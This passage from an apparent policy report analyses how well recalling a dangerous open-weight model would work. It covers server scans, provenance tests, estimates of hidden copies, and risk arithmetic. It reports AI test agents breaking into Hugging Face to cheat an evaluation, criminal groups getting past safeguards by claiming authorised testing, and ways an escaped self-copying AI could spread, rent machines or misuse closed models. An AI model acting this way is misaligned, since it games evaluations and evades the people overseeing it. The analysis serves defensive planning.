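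The results also differ sharply from the OpenRouter data that Lambert and Brand used, in which Meta's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. Meta's Llama was still the most common family on exposed servers in scans that ran through much of the same year. One reason is that OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most used open models each month, so the zero may just mean that no Meta model made the list. A responder who relied on that ranking could declare a model gone while thousands of people were still running it.

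The scans miss private servers, such as a laptop running Ollama with its default setting or a company server behind a firewall, because these don't answer outside requests. SentinelLABS also searched only for Ollama, so it would not have counted servers that run vLLM or other software. Nobody knows how many private servers exist for each exposed one, so the survey total can't be scaled up to cover them.

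SentinelLABS saw 36% of exposed servers only once, while 13%, or about 23,000, accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. Some of the servers seen once may be home computers whose network address changed. A responder would do better to track the roughly 23,000 seen most often, since a change in their number is more likely to reflect a real change in how many servers are running.

The number of exposed servers could fall even if people keep using the model, because a scanner can't distinguish a server that has been moved behind a firewall from one whose owner has deleted the model. The first step in the sample notice above is to cut the network connection, so the number should drop within days, whatever people do with the model afterwards. A firewall may also block incoming connections but leave outgoing ones open, as Kimi K3's sandbox did.

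Scans are more useful for finding people to contact. About 32% of the exposed servers were on the largest cloud platforms, whose operators can pass on a notice or disconnect a machine. Another 32% were on telecom and home networks, where only the internet provider is likely to know who the customer is. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% of the servers. More than 48% listed tool calling as a capability, meaning the model could run functions in other software. The responder should start with these servers because they can do the most damage unattended.

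SentinelLABS grouped models by family, which is not specific enough for a recall. A responder would have to record the identifier that Ollama lists for each model and compare it with the identifiers of the recalled versions in Ollama's library. Sending test questions to a stranger's server is more intrusive than reading its list of models, and may be illegal in some countries without the owner's permission.

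### Identifying the model behind a live service

Many services show users only a text box. The company running the service may not know which base model it uses, or may not want to disclose it. The test by Nikolić and colleagues, described earlier for checking files, needs only a model's answers, so in principle it also works on these services.

When Zhang and colleagues ran it on models set up the way people deploy them, it found only 19.4% of related pairs at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. This is probably because a raw base model continues whatever text it receives, while a deployed version usually receives the text inside a chat format, which changes the first words of its answer. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods found 81.6%.

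The method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* did even worse, at 7.1%, although the paper had reported high detection and almost no false alarms on 693 derivatives of five base models. Zhang and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, Stemma, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Stemma is built for services that return only text:

1. The tester gives the base model 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions, each with its four options in four different orders.
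2. From these the tester keeps 40 that the base model gets wrong in a consistent way, choosing the same incorrect option whatever the order, and that an unrelated model rarely answers in the same way.
3. The tester puts the 40 questions to the live service in all four orders, which makes 160 queries, and counts how often it picks the base model's answer.

In one example, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to follow instructions gave the base model's answer on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

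Zhang and colleagues then added hidden instructions, role-play, retrieved documents or different randomness settings, as a real service might. Stemma found 93.5% of related pairs, again with a 1% false alarm rate. Each check took 38 seconds, so one machine could test 5,000 services in about 53 hours. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, so the earlier doubt about much larger models also applies here.

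As with files, a 1% false-alarm rate is too high to justify an accusation when true matches are rare. Zhang and colleagues say Stemma should not be the only basis for enforcement.

#### A test only the developer can run

The original developer can make false alarms much rarer by testing for the faint trace that the order of the training data leaves in a model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) describes the test. The developer takes passages from its training data, estimates the probability that the live service's model assigns to each one, and checks whether passages from later in training tend to get higher probabilities. If they do, the developer calculates a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the service's model had no connection to the developer's training run.

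The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A p-value of 1 in 100 million requires a correlation about 5.6 times its standard error, which is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of passages. A correlation of 0.1 therefore requires about 3,100 passages, or 200,000 tokens at 64 tokens per passage. A correlation of 0.01 requires about 315,000 passages, or 20 million tokens.

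Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of open Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. They used 100,000 tokens for each Pythia derivative and 5 million for each OLMo derivative. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. Four of the six were derivatives of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, and three of those had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also worked when a service returned only text, without probabilities.

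A responder who tested 100,000 unrelated services at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 million would expect 0.001 false alarms. At Stemma's 1% rate, the responder would expect 1,000. If the responder ran Stemma first, only the services it flagged would need the developer's test.

Outsiders have to trust the developer's result unless the developer shares some of the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that someone else can repeat the test. Developers can also be wrong about their own models. The paper's results strongly suggest that one widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of the data than its documentation states.

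Investigators may have only text that the system wrote during the incident, with no service to query. To trace a model from text alone, Kuditipudi and colleagues retrained copies of it on the last part of its data in a different order, then checked whether the original assigned the text a higher probability than the copies did. On OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave typical p-values of about 0.006 and 0.001. This evidence is useful but far weaker than the query test, and in small-scale trials the method stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as the original training used. Repeating even the last 1% of a very large training run for each copy would also be expensive.

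#### Operators who hide the model

All these tests work best on operators who aren't trying to hide the model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the company running the service may know how Stemma works, but doesn't know the chosen questions and hasn't changed the service to defeat them. They warn that someone who knew where the questions came from could weaken the test, and suggest drawing the questions from private sets.

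In the two other studies, most of the models that escaped detection had been damaged by fine-tuning. Nobody in those studies was trying to hide a model, so the results don't show whether someone could hide one without damaging it. A match is therefore good evidence that a service runs a relative of the recalled model, but a failure to match is weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Figures to publish each week

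A responder could publish three figures every week, each with a known weakness:

| Figure | How to collect it | Why it may look better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Re-uploads found and removed | Search hosting platforms for matching files | Staff may search less, or uploaders may move to other sites |
| Services confirmed stopped | Ask each known service what it now runs, then test it | Services that nobody has identified don't appear |
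| Servers still exposed | Scan the internet, counting servers that appear repeatedly | Owners may block the scan and keep using the model |

A search for **re-uploads** has to cover millions of models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, about 113,000 more than Wei and colleagues had found 25 days earlier. If the two counts are comparable, the platform gains nearly 32,000 models a week. The same study used Hugging Face's public interface to collect every model's list of files, with their sizes in bytes. A responder could do this weekly and look for files of the size expected for the recalled model, because compressing a model in the same format produces nearly the same file size even if the model has been renamed. Unrelated models of the same design would match too, so the responder would still have to compare weights.

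The report should give the number of models searched beside the number of re-uploads found. If staff find 80 re-uploads among 32,000 new models in one week and 40 among 8,000 the next, the count has halved, but the rate has doubled from 0.25% to 0.5%. Publishing the typical time between upload and removal would also help, since a copy that stays up for an hour reaches far fewer people than one that stays up for a month. The report should omit the addresses of copies still online, or it would become an index like the one for Civitai's deleted models.

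**Services confirmed stopped** needs a strict definition. Stemma and the developer's test detect traits that survive fine-tuning, so they would probably still flag a service that had switched to a corrected version made by training the old model further. A service that had moved to another developer's model should stop matching. To confirm that a service that still matches has switched, the responder would need the hash of the file now in use, ideally checked by someone outside the company. A letter from the company promising that it has stopped should be recorded in a separate column.

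The responder should report the number of exposed servers by model size and by whether they can call tools. If the total falls by half but most of the remaining servers can call tools, the recall has missed the servers that matter most.

### Estimating the copies that nobody found

These figures exclude copies that a search missed. If two teams search separately, the overlap between their results gives an estimate of the total. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

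Suppose one team searches Hugging Face by file size and finds 300 re-uploads. A second team follows links from forums and user reports, without seeing the first team's results, and finds 200. They have 120 in common. The second team found 120 of the first team's 300, or 40%. If it found 40% of all re-uploads, its 200 imply a total of 500:

total ≈ (300 × 200) ÷ 120 = 500

Together the teams found 380 different copies (300 + 200 − 120), which leaves about 120 of the estimated 500 not yet found. Chance alone would make the estimated total uncertain by about 45 in either direction.

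The calculation assumes that every copy is equally easy to find, which is false when people deliberately hide copies. Suppose another 400 copies sit in private channels that neither team can enter. The teams would still find 300 and 200 copies, with 120 in common, and would still estimate a total of 500 when the true total was 900.

Partial hiding has a similar effect. Suppose the 400 copies are on public pages but disguised so well that each team has a 5% chance of finding any one of them. On average, the first team would then find 320 copies and the second 220, and both would find 121 of the same copies. The estimate would rise to about 580, still far below 900. Hidden copies add very little to either team's results and almost nothing to the overlap, so the estimate mostly reflects the copies that were easy to find.

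The estimate can also be far too high, for example if one team searches only Hugging Face and the other only ModelScope, because they would find almost no copies in common. The teams should cover the same sites in the same week and agree beforehand on what counts as the same copy. They should also not share leads until both have finished, since sharing them would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

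Without adjustment, this method would undercount exposed servers. If a single scan had a 90% chance of catching each of SentinelLABS's 23,000 persistent servers and a 1% chance of catching each of the 152,000 others, two scans would each find about 22,200 servers, with about 18,600 in common. The formula would then give an estimate of about 26,500 servers instead of 175,000. Many of the 152,000 were online only briefly, so the true number in any one week would be lower than 175,000, but the estimate would still be only slightly higher than the number of persistent servers. Estimating the persistent and occasional servers separately would reduce the error, but it would still miss servers that never answer a scan.

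## How much risk the measures remove

Weekly figures can measure how many copies of a recalled model have stopped running, but some copies are more dangerous than others. A company's e-mail assistant and a criminal's hacking tool may use the same amount of computing, but stopping the e-mail assistant removes much less risk. An estimate of the risk removed has to give more weight to the more dangerous copies.

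### A simple estimate

The estimate needs three numbers for each group of users: its share of the computing capacity that runs the recalled model, the fraction of that capacity that stops running it, and the danger of each unit of capacity. Danger is the harm expected from a unit over the following months, compared with a unit that runs an ordinary office tool.

risk removed = sum of (share × fraction stopped × danger) ÷ sum of (share × danger)

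| Group | Share of capacity | Fraction that stops | Danger per unit | Share × danger | Danger removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed services | 60% | 95% | 1 | 60 | 57 |
| Rented machines | 25% | 50% | 1 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Private hardware | 14% | 20% | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Hostile users, and copies that the AI runs itself | 1% | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 72.3% | | 149 | 72.3 |

All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured where open-weight models run or how many users would respond to a recall. They are for a model about the size of Kimi K3, which few people can run at home.

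The recall stops about 72% of capacity but removes about 49% of the risk, because each hostile unit counts 50 times as much as an ordinary one. With that weighting, the total danger is 149, and the recall removes 72.3 of it.

A recall would work less well for a laptop-sized model because private owners would run most of the copies. With 25% of capacity on managed services, 15% on rented machines, 59% on private hardware and the same hostile 1%, the same rates of stopping would remove 43% of capacity and 29% of the risk.

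### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the large-model figures. When the hostile share changes, the other groups' shares shrink or grow in proportion to their size.

| Assumption | Pessimistic value | Risk removed | Optimistic value | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed services that stop (95%) | 70% | 38% | 100% | 51% |
| Rented machines that stop (50%) | 10% | 42% | 90% | 55% |
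| Private hardware that stops (20%) | 0% | 47% | 60% | 52% |
| Danger of a hostile unit (50) | 200 | 24% | 10 | 66% |
| Hostile share of capacity (1%) | 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 70% |

The two assumptions about hostile copies matter far more than the three about cooperation, partly because a hostile unit's danger has no upper limit, while the fraction of a group that stops can't exceed 100%. If a hostile unit were 1,000 times as dangerous as an office tool, the recall would remove only 7% of the risk.

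Even with full cooperation from every managed service, rented machine and private owner, the recall would therefore remove at most 66% of the risk, because the hostile 1% accounts for a third of it. Finding and stopping half of that 1% would raise the risk removed from 49% to 65% without persuading any more businesses to switch.

The estimated risk reduction depends less on how dangerous ordinary private copies are. An agent on a home server may be unmonitored, so a responder could reasonably count private hardware as twice as dangerous as a managed service. Doing so lowers the estimate only from 49% to 46%.

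The estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out two things. First, some harm happens before anyone stops a copy. If that is a third of the harm, the recall removes 32% of the risk. Second, some operators would stop as soon as they heard the news, even without an organised recall. If they made up 30 of the 72 points of capacity, the recall would account for only the other 42 points and would remove 28% of the risk.

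### What people switch to

The estimate also treats a stopped copy as harmless, but most people who stop using one model will start using another. If the replacement is 10% as dangerous as the recalled model, the recall's risk reduction shrinks by 10%, from 49% to 44%. If it is half as dangerous, the reduction is 24%, and if it is 90% as dangerous, the reduction is 5%.

How much risk a recall removes depends on what made the model dangerous. A tendency to seek control might be peculiar to one model, in which case almost any replacement would be safer. All strong models are skilled at hacking, so someone using a recalled model for that loses little by switching to another.

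Open models are a few months behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index of general capability. The gap in hacking skill seems a little wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months as of October and lists GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, as the strongest open model.

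AISI's July 2026 evaluation, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured the gap between open and closed models directly. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and none includes defenders who fight back. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

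A recall, however, pushes many people from one open model to another, and the gap between open models is smaller. In AISI's tests on short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from November 2025, while GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026. An attacker who lost GLM-5.2 and moved to DeepSeek V4-Pro would therefore have lost about three months of progress on short tasks, and somewhat more on long attacks.

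The setback would not have lasted long, because Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June and published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. In the hypothetical case, the incident happens three months after release, and by then a better open model may already be available.

Misusers who lose access to a recalled model may find newer models less useful as replacements. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba and Tencent, like Moonshot, have weakened the offensive hacking abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. If other developers do the same, an older model without those precautions would be harder to replace, and recalling it would remove more risk. The effect is small so far, because Moonshot's K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on the company's own hacking benchmark.

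### The case that a recall does little

People who want to misuse a model have the most reason to keep it and ignore a recall notice. An AI system that acts for itself may have the same incentive. A recall therefore mostly stops copies that were never going to cause harm, and anyone determined to misuse a model can switch to a similar one.

Recent attacks support the point about switching. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an operation by a Chinese-linked spy group that the American security company calls Vapor Panda. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies, in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October.

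CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company told another outlet the group had compromised about 140, but this figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

The group used ARTEX, a free attack program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. A person chose the targets and gave instructions at decision points. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

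ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, but the group also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the program's documentation suggests it also works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. An operator who lost access to DeepSeek could presumably switch ARTEX to another model by changing its settings.

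Switching would cost money, though not much for a government. At AISI's prices, 100 million tokens of hacking work cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one of the October intrusions, which would cost about $17 with DeepSeek and $1,190 with Opus at the same rates. Even if all 200 targets had needed as much, which is unlikely, the Opus bill would have been about $240,000. These estimates are rough because AISI's runs and the real intrusion had different ratios of text read to text written.

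Attackers can also use closed models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, covers a separate CrowdStrike study of attacks between May and August. The four groups mostly used versions of Claude, a closed model, along with DeepSeek's open models. They often got past the safeguards by claiming that they were doing authorised security testing. Recalling the DeepSeek models would have left these groups with Claude, which they used most.

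ARTEX's author took the original code down in October because of the misuse, but iTnews reports that copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. Many of the models Civitai banned also stayed available after the ban.

These attacks are strong evidence that a recall would do little about deliberate misuse. In every case people chose to attack and used whatever model helped them, so the model was replaceable. The attacks are weaker evidence about a model that acts on its own. If a model's own tendencies caused a takeover attempt, moving its users to a different model would remove the cause.

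### The case that it does a lot

A takeover would probably need many copies working for a long time, and large models need expensive machines. Most of those machines belong to companies that would rather not run a dangerous system. On this view, the hostile 1% matters less than the estimate suggests, because it could not grow without using the other 99%.

A laptop that could read 500 tokens a second would take 32 days to read the 1.4 billion tokens from one of the October intrusions, and nearly 18 years for 200 such intrusions. Software can shorten these times considerably by avoiding rereading some of the text. But attacking hundreds of organisations within days requires far more computing than a few private machines can supply, so the attacker has to use a provider.

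Many infected machines may also depend on very few copies of the model. Help Net Security reports that the security company Kaspersky uncovered a separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The language model ran on the attackers' server, while the malicious program on each victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received. Shutting down that one server would have stopped the AI's part in the whole campaign. If an escaped AI system worked this way, providers would only have to find the few large clusters running its model.

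A recall also delays anyone trying to use the model, which gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can prepare. This time matters more now that AI shortens the gap between a fix and an attack. In a test Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 per release.

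A delay helps only if people use it to protect themselves. In the October campaign, Vapor Panda's operator gave the AI agents a 2022 export from a Greek government mail server. The authentication keys in it still worked, probably because nobody had changed them for four years. The agents used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read e-mail. A month's delay would not have helped that office, although a public warning about a specific danger might get more attention than general advice to change old keys.

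Attacks can also move faster than a recall. iTnews reports that Microsoft found another Chinese-linked group using ARTEX had, in several cases, gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. By the time an inference provider responds to a recall request, copies that are already attacking may have done much of their damage, so a recall would mainly delay copies that have not started.

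A model's large size may protect against a takeover only for a limited time. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, a home computer could run a model roughly as capable as the recalled one within about a year of the recall. The smaller model might not have the same dangerous tendency, but its users would not need a provider to run it.

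### A lone misuser

Someone who wants to use the recalled model to break into a hospital's network loses access only if they relied on a provider and haven't kept the weights. If half of these attackers lose access and the best replacement is 90% as useful to them, the recall removes 5% of the risk. If the replacement is only 40% as useful, the recall removes 30%.

The lower figure seems more realistic in 2026. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who sent instructions over Telegram to a DeepSeek model, which found targets and started attacks on its own. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the hacker also tried Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in a limited way. Losing DeepSeek would have delayed the hacker by perhaps an afternoon, because they had already set up several other models, including Qwen.

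One attempt to use DeepSeek to exploit a weakness failed, and Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to manual hacking combined with the AI's searches. A slightly weaker model makes even less difference when a person supplies the missing skill.

Other defences do more against lone misusers because they work whichever model the attacker chooses. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists CrowdStrike's advice, including changing old keys and searching for traces that ARTEX leaves, such as an unusual folder name. The four groups in the earlier CrowdStrike study had left their servers open to the internet, which let researchers see what they were doing. For this kind of threat, hunting for attackers' servers is probably a better use of time than persuading small businesses to change models.

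### A coordinated group of AI copies

Here the simple estimate can mislead in the other direction, because it adds up separate dangers and ignores growth. If copies can start new copies, their number can grow very fast or fall to zero, depending on how many each one starts before somebody shuts it down.

Suppose each copy starts three others. If enough machines were available, one copy would lead to 59,049 in the tenth round of copying. A recall that closed 72% of the places where a new copy could run would remove nearly all of the risk, because each copy would then start only 0.84 others on average and the group would die out after about six copies in total.

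If each copy would otherwise start *n* others, the group shrinks only if the recall closes more than 1 − 1/*n* of the available places. This threshold is 50% when *n* is two, 67% when it is three and 80% when it is five. If *n* is five, a 72% recall leaves each copy starting about 1.4 others, so the group keeps growing. But the tenth round would contain about 26 copies instead of nearly 10 million, which would give investigators much longer to find them.

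In this scenario, a few points of extra cooperation can decide whether the group grows, which reverses the earlier finding that cooperation matters least. The effort to stop rented machines raised the simple estimate by only a few points, but here it would become one of the most useful parts of the recall.

The calculation has a serious weakness because new copies don't have to run where the model ran before. A system with stolen money could rent machines from a cloud company that never hosted the model. The share of places that a recall closes therefore depends more on whether cloud companies watch for new customers who load the recalled model than on how many existing users stop. If they stop existing users but don't check new ones, each copy may still start three others. Cloud companies could at least notice an order for a cluster of 32 accelerators, but a laptop-sized model could spread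 to ordinary computers that no cloud company controls.

An escaped agent that runs on the recalled model might also send its hacking work to a closed model and claim that the work was authorised, as the four criminal groups did. This would let it do more with fewer copies of itself, and the recall would not affect the closed model. The closed model's developer could still detect the requests and close the account.

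The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the nearest real example of a coordinated group. According to OpenAI, AI agents it was testing broke in to find secret information that would help them cheat in an evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and spread into several internal systems over a weekend. The models were OpenAI's own, so the company could stop them at the source. If the weights had been published, investigators would have had to find every server running the model, which would probably have taken longer than a weekend.

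### An unnoticed fault in ordinary products

Suppose the recalled model sometimes copies passwords to an outside server when it works as a coding assistant, and nobody noticed for three months. The businesses that use it don't want this. The harm comes from the fault, so hostile users are no more dangerous than anyone else, and the recall removes the full 72%. If the replacement models are 5% as dangerous, perhaps because a few share the fault, the recall removes 69%.

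A recall works most like an ordinary product recall in this scenario, and the main obstacle is that owners may not know they run the model. If 15% of the capacity in every group runs unrecognised derivatives, the figure falls to 58%. Provenance testing and clear notices would do more good than pressure on people who refuse to stop.

The share of risk removed also depends on where the fault causes harm. Unattended agents on private hardware may be more dangerous than copies on managed services, because no one would notice them leaking passwords. If they are five times as dangerous, the recall removes 54% of the risk, before allowing for replacements or unrecognised copies. A responder could remove more by asking private owners to disconnect the model from their other software. More owners might agree to that than to giving the model up, because it is a smaller request.

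A corrected version from the same developer could still have this fault, so it needs testing. Managed services are best placed to test it because they can try it on a small share of their traffic and withdraw it if the fault returns.

### Losing a tool that defenders need

A recall takes the model away from people who use it well, and they are the most likely to comply. The clearest example comes from the same break-in at Hugging Face, where security staff wanted AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They tried leading closed models first, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code. CBS News names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

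The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, work out which passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days, and that neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. The company adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

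A recall of GLM-5.2 in June would probably have covered the copy that Hugging Face used. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies it as a quantized version that NVIDIA published, so a list of derivatives would have included it. Hugging Face would have had to remove the file from its platform and stop using it internally, a few weeks before it needed the model.

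Even so, the loss might have been small, because DeepSeek V4-Pro was already available and the staff mainly needed an open model that could read attack logs and lacked strict safeguards. If attackers can easily switch to a similar model, defenders can too, which weakens both the case for a recall and the case against it. Recalling a model that has no equal would hurt defenders more, but it would also hinder attackers more.

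Defenders are still at a disadvantage, because they obey the recall and attackers may not. A security team also has to find, install and test a replacement model, possibly in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. Because that model could be recalled, they would do better to prepare two, from different developers.

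A recall could let vetted security teams keep an isolated copy of the model. This makes sense for a model that people misuse, but not for one suspected of acting for itself. During the Hugging Face investigation, GLM-5.2 read the attackers' commands and a list of stolen credentials. Nobody should give such material to a model that may have tried to take control of other systems, and that model's account of an incident would be hard to trust.

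People who defend computer systems disagree about how much open models in general help them. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Many of the signatories sell products that benefit from open models, and Anthropic sells closed models. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

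By the simple estimate, 51% of the risk remains after the recall in the main example, so weaker defences would have to increase that remaining risk by roughly 94% to cancel the benefit. For a lone misuser, the recall removes only 5% of the risk, so an increase of about 5% would cancel it. Defenders' loss of a good tool could plausibly increase the risk by that much.

### Who pays for a recall

Suppose that 20,000 organisations spend an average of $5,000 each on switching models, or $100 million in total. Suppose also that the incident leaves a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. A recall that removes 49% of this risk would save about $490 million in expected losses, far more than it costs, but one that removes 5% would save $50 million, half its cost.

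These figures are invented too, and the chance of a disaster is the hardest to estimate, so the useful result is the break-even point. If a recall costs $100 million, removing 49% of the risk is worthwhile when the chance of the disaster is above about 0.2%, but removing 5% is worthwhile only when it is above 2%. A responder who is unsure whether the model or a person caused the incident could still justify the recall that removes 49%. If the recall would remove only 5%, the money would be better spent on changing passwords and updating software.

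The total also doesn't show which users a recall burdens most. In the study of cloud regions that Gomes cites, only 39 countries had a cloud region, and only 30 had one with GPUs. Elsewhere, organisations often choose between a small open model on an ordinary server and a foreign company's service. If the small model is recalled and the recommended replacement is a hosted one, they may have to send their data abroad or give up the tool. A recall notice could include a replacement that runs on the same server, even if it is weaker than the hosted alternatives.
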